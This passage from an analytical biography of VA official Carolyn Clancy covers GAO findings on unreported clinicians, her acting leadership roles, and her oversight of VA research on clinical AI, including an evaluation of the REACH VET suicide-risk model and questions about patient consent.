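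The hospitals did worse at reporting clinicians. Nine had lost some or all of their right to practise at the hospital or had left while under review. VHA policy required the hospitals to report all nine to the National Practitioner Data Bank, but they had reported only one, well after the 15-day deadline. They had reported none to the state licensing boards, which can suspend a doctor's licence.

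Failing to report these clinicians puts patients at other hospitals at risk. One VA hospital reached an agreement for a clinician to resign and did not report the clinician. Two years later, a non-VA hospital in the same city revoked the clinician's privileges for the same reason. Another VA hospital ended a contractor's services after two weeks because of patient abuse and also made no report. The contractor later gained privileges at a different VA hospital.

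GAO traced most of this to confusion and neglect. Officials at one hospital failed to report six clinicians because they did not know reporting was their job. Officials at two hospitals wrongly believed they could not report contractors. One regional network had stopped its audits because of staff turnover, and the standard audit tool covered committee minutes instead of the reviews themselves.

GAO visited five hospitals chosen for their variety, so its findings cannot be used to estimate how often this happened across VHA. But some of the causes lay in national VHA policy, which set no deadline for starting a review and did not require hospitals to document every type of review. The same weak rules applied to hospitals GAO did not visit.

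Clancy bears more responsibility here than in the waiting-list scandal. She was at VHA for the whole period GAO examined, and for roughly half of it her job covered auditing and oversight. The hospitals and networks failed first, the main policies predated her tenure, and GAO did not single her out. Still, an office responsible for oversight should have noticed that a regional network had stopped doing its audits.

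### Executive in Charge

Poonam Alaigh, the acting head of VHA, left on 7 October 2017, and Clancy replaced her on an interim basis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *VA's acting undersecretary for health steps down*. As Executive in Charge, Clancy had the full authority of the Under Secretary until she moved to the research office in July 2018. GAO published its findings five weeks after she started, so she led the organisation that had to respond to them.

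VA accepted all four of GAO's recommendations. *VA Health Leaders Failed to Protect Patients from Inept Doctors* (2017) reports that Gerard Cox, who had taken over Clancy's previous job on an acting basis, accepted the findings at a House hearing that November and said reforms were under way. VA promised a new policy by September 2018 and a better audit tool by October 2018, but Clancy had left by then.

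VA accepted the criticism quickly, but making the changes took much longer. The recommendations page for GAO's *VA Health Care* (2017) shows that VHA introduced new tracking and audit tools in December 2019 and issued the revised policy in April 2023. GAO now counts all four recommendations as implemented. Clancy can take some credit for the quick acceptance, but she was not in the job long enough to see the changes through, and her successors were responsible for most of the delay.

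The changes did not fully solve the problem either. GAO's *Veterans Health Care* (2026) covers 104 clinicians at five VHA facilities between January 2020 and July 2024. The facilities generally followed the rules when they monitored a clinician, an improvement on the 21 cases with no monitoring. But all five had missing or incomplete records, and they had never started the process of deciding whether to report seven of the clinicians. One facility suspended all of a clinician's privileges but let the clinician keep treating patients. GAO found that the new tools could not check every deadline and document, and made seven more recommendations. VA agreed with them, at least in principle.

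### Acting Deputy Secretary

From January to July 2021, Clancy was second-in-command of the VA, a department of more than 424,000 employees. Her main task on record was a review of the troubled new electronic health record, which VA had first installed in Spokane, Washington, in October 2020. In his Department of Veterans Affairs testimony to the Senate, Secretary Denis McDonough said that he had ordered the review and that Clancy had supervised it. VA held back the next installation, in Columbus, Ohio, until the review was complete (Edwards, 2021, *VA Waiting for Completed Strategic Review Before EHR Rollout Resumes*). Clancy later described the resulting cost controls and management changes to a House subcommittee. Donald Remy was confirmed as permanent deputy on 15 July, and Clancy returned to the research office before anyone could tell whether these measures worked.

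## Overseeing research and artificial intelligence at the VA

On 22 July 2018 Clancy took charge of the Office of Discovery, Education and Affiliate Networks (DEAN), the VHA office for research, clinical training and ties with medical schools. She held this post longer than any of her others at the VA. According to the VA biography hosted by the American Medical Association, the office's job is to share knowledge among VA researchers, teachers and clinicians, and between them and outside institutions.

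In this job, she appeared before Congress twice in 2024 to discuss artificial intelligence. On 15 February she accompanied Charles Worthington, VA's chief technology officer and chief AI officer, to a House health subcommittee hearing, where he gave VA's statement and she answered questions. On 13 May she was the lead witness at the subcommittee's hearing in Iowa City. The House Committee on Veterans' Affairs published the transcripts as *Artificial Intelligence at VA* (2025) and *Iowa* (2025).

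Clancy said in February that VA had ties with every medical school in the country and that about 60% of its doctors also held a post at an affiliated school. In her written statement in May, she reported that Iowa had 102 active VA researchers working on 254 projects, with about $34 million from VA's Office of Research and Development. Some of the work at Iowa City's eye research centre used AI, including projects to improve the diagnosis of glaucoma and to judge the severity and cause of swelling in the optic nerve.

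Much of VA's AI research did not have "AI" in its title. Clancy told the February hearing that researchers studying cancer and other diseases were building tools to predict which patients would do worst. During the pandemic, VA had predicted which hospitalized COVID patients were most likely to die in the following months, so that doctors would not send them home first.

VA also had a National Artificial Intelligence Institute, a network of AI centres at its hospitals that did research and tested AI tools. The institute was part of VHA, and its director, Gil Alterovitz, was also VHA's chief AI officer. Worthington credited Alterovitz and his colleagues with pioneering it but did not say whether it reported to Clancy. She clearly oversaw much of the research behind VA's AI, but calling her the head of AI at VA would overstate her role.

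### From a model to better care

Clancy had been involved with predictive models before she took the research job. *Insights from advanced analytics at the Veterans Health Administration*, published in July 2014, has nine authors, and the University of Washington's *Publication Author* page lists her third. Stephan Fihn, a primary care doctor and VHA official, was the lead author.

VHA's records covered 1.6 billion patient encounters and 1.5 billion pharmacy orders, according to Nextgov's *Analytics could drive the future of VistA* (2014). It was difficult to get useful information from them without overwhelming doctors. Fihn said the complexity of the task "almost always exceeds the cognitive capabilities of providers".

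The Care Assessment Need (CAN) score estimates how likely a patient is to enter hospital or die. Government Executive's *How VA Is Using Big Data* (2013) explains that good outpatient care can keep people out of hospital, but that VHA's doctors had not always had the information they needed to provide it. The score was one answer to this problem. Nurses can use it to direct their limited time to the patients most likely to need it.

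A score can also become less accurate over time, so testing a model once, before launch, is not enough. HMP Global Learning Network's *Ensuring Accuracy in Clinical AI* reports a VA study of the CAN score between 2016 and 2021. The score's positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who go on to have the predicted outcome, fell by 4%. Because VHA used the score on more than five million veterans, that drop meant about 18,000 extra false alarms. False positives rose from 61% to 69% of palliative care referrals.

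In 2022 Clancy and other VA researchers looked back on more than ten years of building and using such models. They wrote that people still disagreed about how to validate, evaluate and implement them.

Buying AI from a company brought other delays. Charles Rockefeller, co-founder of CuraPatient, told the February hearing that the company had won the institute's first AI competition in 2019. It then spent more than two years and thousands of hours seeking the security certification that the government requires for cloud services, which involved 421 controls. Rockefeller named Clancy among the officials who had helped. Almost five years after the win, he described the system as "soon to be mission ready".

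Some of this delay is needed to protect patients' records. But Rockefeller also complained that by the time VA signs a fixed-price contract, the technology may be out of date. AI has advanced quickly enough since 2019 that this complaint is hard to dismiss.

### Who decides, and who is liable

Gregory Murphy, a congressman and urologist, told the February hearing that guidelines in his specialty were once written as suggestions but now repeatedly used the word "should" for what clinicians do. He expected the same of AI. He asked who would be liable if a doctor disagreed with the software's recommendation and the patient was harmed.

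Clancy answered that many physicians prefer the term "augmented intelligence", meaning AI that supports a clinician's judgement rather than replacing it. She gave the example of VA researchers who were trying to predict which men would do well after their first treatment for prostate cancer and which would need much closer monitoring. She said VA did not know enough to get "anywhere close to should".

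This is a sensible way to use an unproven tool, but it doesn't answer Murphy's question. If the clinician always has the last word, patients will presumably sue the clinician. The software may even increase the legal risk for a doctor who overrules it, because a lawyer can point to the advice the doctor ignored. Doctors who know this may defer to the software while remaining formally in charge.

VHA also already had a predictive model whose output clinicians were expected to act on. REACH VET flags enrolled veterans at high risk of suicide. *The Veterans Health Administration REACH VET Program* explains that VHA policy requires a provider to review the care of every veteran in the top 0.1% of estimated risk and to contact them, though the clinician decides what treatment to offer.

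That seems a reasonable compromise, since an unnecessary phone call does little harm and a missed one could lead to a death. Aaron Eagan, a VA official who worked on the programme, told Federal News Network that VA relied on the veteran's own provider to judge what was clinically appropriate, partly to avoid stigmatising people.

Mahsaw Mansoor, an eye doctor in training at the University of Iowa, described a system that is harder to call "augmented intelligence." LumineticsCore, which the Food and Drug Administration approved in 2018, diagnoses diabetic eye disease from photographs without a physician looking at them. A camera operator with little training can use it in a primary care clinic, and only patients with a positive result need to see a specialist.

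Mansoor had an interest in the product, which her mentor's company sells, but her argument for it is strong. She said that more than 85% of patients with diabetes were missing their annual eye exam, and that over a quarter of American counties had no eye care provider. Insisting on a human in the loop makes most sense where one is available, and for a farmer who lives hours from an ophthalmologist, the realistic alternative to an AI diagnosis is often no diagnosis.

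### Evidence of benefit

Clancy also argued that VA should know whether a tool helps patients before relying on it. Mariannette Miller-Meeks, the subcommittee's chair, had opened the February hearing with a cautionary example from outside VA. An AI tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, had raised alerts for 18% of hospital patients and still missed 67% of sepsis cases. Clancy said that tool had perhaps suffered from "an excess of enthusiasm".

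Congressman Matt Rosendale then asked whether VA had information showing that AI could analyse a test more accurately than a doctor could by eye. "We do not have that information," Clancy replied, adding that it would be hugely important. She mentioned women who were being offered an AI reading of their mammogram for an extra $40. Most of the physicians interviewed for an article about the offer had no idea whether the reading was worth the money.

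The answer was honest but awkward, because VA was already using AI. Worthington had just told the subcommittee that VA was tracking more than 100 uses of AI, 40 of them in operation. They included software that helps radiologists read chest scans. Worthington said that many of the tools were part of medical devices approved by the Food and Drug Administration, so the agency had examined them. But approval does not show that a tool improves on what VA's doctors would have done without it, which is roughly what Rosendale wanted to know.

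### Testing the claims for REACH VET

REACH VET is the best test of Clancy's standard, because she made specific claims about its effects and VA researchers had published an evaluation. In February she said that VA had seen a decrease in suicide attempts and "a subsequent decrease in all cause mortality", though it was hard to say how much of the decrease in mortality involved suicide. In May she said "with complete confidence" that suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts had both decreased.

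The model runs once a month on the records of everyone who has used VHA care in the past two years. *REACH VET* (2018), a set of Department of Veterans Affairs slides about the programme, lists the model's variables. They include obvious ones, such as earlier suicide attempts, depression and recent discharge from a psychiatric ward, and less obvious ones, such as arthritis, statins and living in the western United States. The model identified about 6,700 veterans a month.

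Every VHA facility used the programme, though Miller-Meeks told the Iowa hearing that it was active at 28 sites. Those were the sites that had received extra help to start it.

Many veterans enter the top 0.1% just after a crisis, and people in crisis often improve somewhat whatever anyone does. In a simple before-and-after comparison, that improvement would look like an effect of REACH VET. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) therefore made two further comparisons in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*. They applied the model to records from 2014 and 2015 to find veterans it would have flagged before the programme existed. In both periods, they also looked at veterans just below the cutoff, in the top 0.3% but not the top 0.1%.

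The table shows how the share of veterans with a documented suicide attempt changed from the six months before the model identified them to the six months after.

| Period | Top 0.1% | Just below the cutoff | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before REACH VET (2014–2015) | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |
| With REACH VET (2017–2018) | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |

Attempts fell in every group, as one would expect, but they fell more among the highest-risk veterans, and that gap was 2 percentage points wider once the programme existed. Adjusting for age and sex raised the estimate to 5 points. The groups were similar in both, so such a large change is surprising, and the smaller figure is safer to rely on.

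Clancy's claim about suicide attempts therefore has decent support. The study was not a randomised trial, and the groups' earlier trends were not perfectly parallel even after all the comparisons. But clinicians who watch a patient more closely probably record more of that patient's attempts, which would hide some of the benefit. Veterans in the programme also missed fewer appointments and had fewer psychiatric admissions. The study did not measure suicidal thoughts, so it does not support that part of her claim.

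Her claim about deaths was wrong. During the programme, 2.17% of flagged veterans died within six months, compared with 1.95% of similar veterans before it. Deaths rose by a similar proportion among veterans just below the cutoff, so the programme probably didn't cause the increase, but there was no sign of a decrease. McCarthy and his co-authors had published these findings more than two years before the hearing.

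Clancy may have been remembering an older result. The VA's 2018 slides list "less all-cause mortality" among the early findings for veterans identified between March and May 2017. The larger study did not confirm this finding.

Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed veterans for up to two years and again found no association between the program and mortality, which makes the claim even harder to defend. Their two-year estimate for deaths from all causes is compatible with anything from a 5% reduction to a 12% increase, so a large benefit is unlikely.

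The evidence on whether REACH VET reduces or increases suicide itself is much weaker. Suicide is rare even among high-risk veterans, and the two-year estimate ranges from a 32% reduction to a 24% increase. Dent and colleagues calculated that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over one year. REACH VET might prevent some suicides, but no study so far has been large enough to show it.

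REACH VET could not prevent most suicides among VA patients, however, because its model flags so few people. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* found that 98.1% of the VA patients who died by suicide were not among those the model had flagged as high-risk. Only about 1 in 2,000 of the patients it did flag died by suicide. According to the 2018 slides, flagged veterans have 33 times the average risk of suicide over the following month. But they are only one patient in a thousand, so they would account for about 3% of that month's suicides.

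At the Iowa hearing, Julia Brownley, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked what happened to the 6,700 veterans flagged each month. Clancy promised to send more detailed figures. McCarthy and colleagues had already published part of the answer, reporting that between March 2017 and December 2018 the share of flagged veterans whose care a clinician reviewed rose from 46% to 88%, and the share whom staff tried to contact rose from 43% to 86%. About seven in ten of those attempts succeeded.

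### Telling veterans

Rosendale's main complaint in February was that VA was using AI on veterans without telling them, a practice he called "dangerous" and "dishonest". At a January hearing, he had asked Worthington and Alterovitz whether VA had a duty to notify veterans when it put their information into an AI model or used AI for an analysis that affected them. They had seemed to agree that it did. In February he asked when VA would start notifying veterans, and Worthington had no date.

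Clancy replied that VA was still developing its processes and standards and had begun with a broad ethical framework for protecting the privacy of veterans' data. Worthington said VA might base its disclosures on its inventory of AI uses, after rewriting that technical document in language patients could understand. Neither answer addressed the objection that VA should have settled these things before it started using the tools.

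But Rosendale had conflated notification, which is telling patients that VA uses AI, with informed consent, which is explaining what that involves and letting them refuse. Notification takes little effort, and it is hard to think of a good reason for VA not to have done it. Consent takes more, and by May the discussion had turned to whether it was practical. Miller-Meeks asked how cumbersome it would be to get a veteran's permission every time a clinician used AI.

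Clancy said the need for informed consent depended on how an AI tool was used. If it involved veterans' health information or information that could identify them, she said, "informed consent will be part of it". Otherwise, VA might not need it. She added that VA was still working out which uses would require consent, following an executive order on AI from the previous October.

Clancy's example of a tool that needs no consent was software that a VA facility in California had used to schedule nurses across the whole hospital instead of unit by unit. It also assigned mandatory overtime more fairly. The example easily fits the rule, and the nurses have the most reason to want a say in it.

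Ambient dictation software listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note. Murphy had called the idea a "quantum leap" for doctors worn out by paperwork. Clancy had seen a live demonstration, which she found "quite amazing", and VA planned to try the technology in its simulation centre in Orlando. She told the Iowa hearing that veterans would have to give informed consent to join the pilots, which would also show VA how onerous getting consent was. This was a good plan because a recording of a private conversation is sensitive, the patient is already in the room to be asked, and a patient who says no loses nothing, since the doctor can type the note as before.

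REACH VET does not fit the rule at all. It processes every recent patient's records, using some of the most sensitive information VA has, including suicide attempts, psychiatric diagnoses and homelessness, yet VHA does not ask for consent first. According to the 2018 slides, providers should tell a flagged veteran that VA has identified them as someone who may benefit from more care. Flagged veterans therefore find out afterwards, if the provider reaches them, and the other 99.9% of patients get no such notice through this process.

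There is a good case for running REACH VET without first asking veterans for consent. Some of the veterans at greatest risk are also the hardest to reach, and a programme that required their signed consent would miss many of them. Eagan told Federal News Network that he had expected the calls to annoy veterans, but that his team had received no complaints. Doctors also routinely check their patients' records for signs of danger without asking permission.

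But in that case Clancy's rule was too broad. Using health information shouldn't by itself mean a tool needs consent, since nearly every useful tool in medicine uses it. A better test is what the tool does to the patient, and what the patient would lose if VA had to ask for consent first. By that test, ambient dictation needs consent and REACH VET probably doesn't, but VA should still tell every patient plainly that it runs such a model. Telling them would have answered the stronger part of Rosendale's complaint.

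### After the hearings

VA kept REACH VET despite its disappointing results on mortality. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that VA has revised the model, as REACH VET 2.0, to take better account of women's experiences. The original was built for an overwhelmingly male population, and about 93% of the veterans in the 2021 evaluation were men. VA's annual spending on suicide prevention had grown from about $4.4 million in 2008 to nearly $700 million, while the veteran suicide rate stayed flat. Members of Congress still wanted VA to use the model more widely.

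VA's management of AI has been slower to improve. In July 2023 it adopted a framework requiring AI to be effective, safe, fair and monitored, among other things. The following February, Miller-Meeks complained that VHA's regional networks were running separate and sometimes duplicate projects, and that it was hard to tell how VA was doing against its own AI strategy. Worthington agreed that publishing measures of progress would be a good idea. In 2026 the VA inspector general still found weak governance of AI at VHA. The finding was about the organisation and does not show that Clancy or her research office was at fault.

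Clancy still held the post in early 2025. Research!America's *2025 Advocacy Awards* (2025) lists her by her DEAN title among the honourees at a ceremony on 12 March that year, where she received an award for medical research advocacy. She had retired by the time the American Hospital Association announced its 2026 award.
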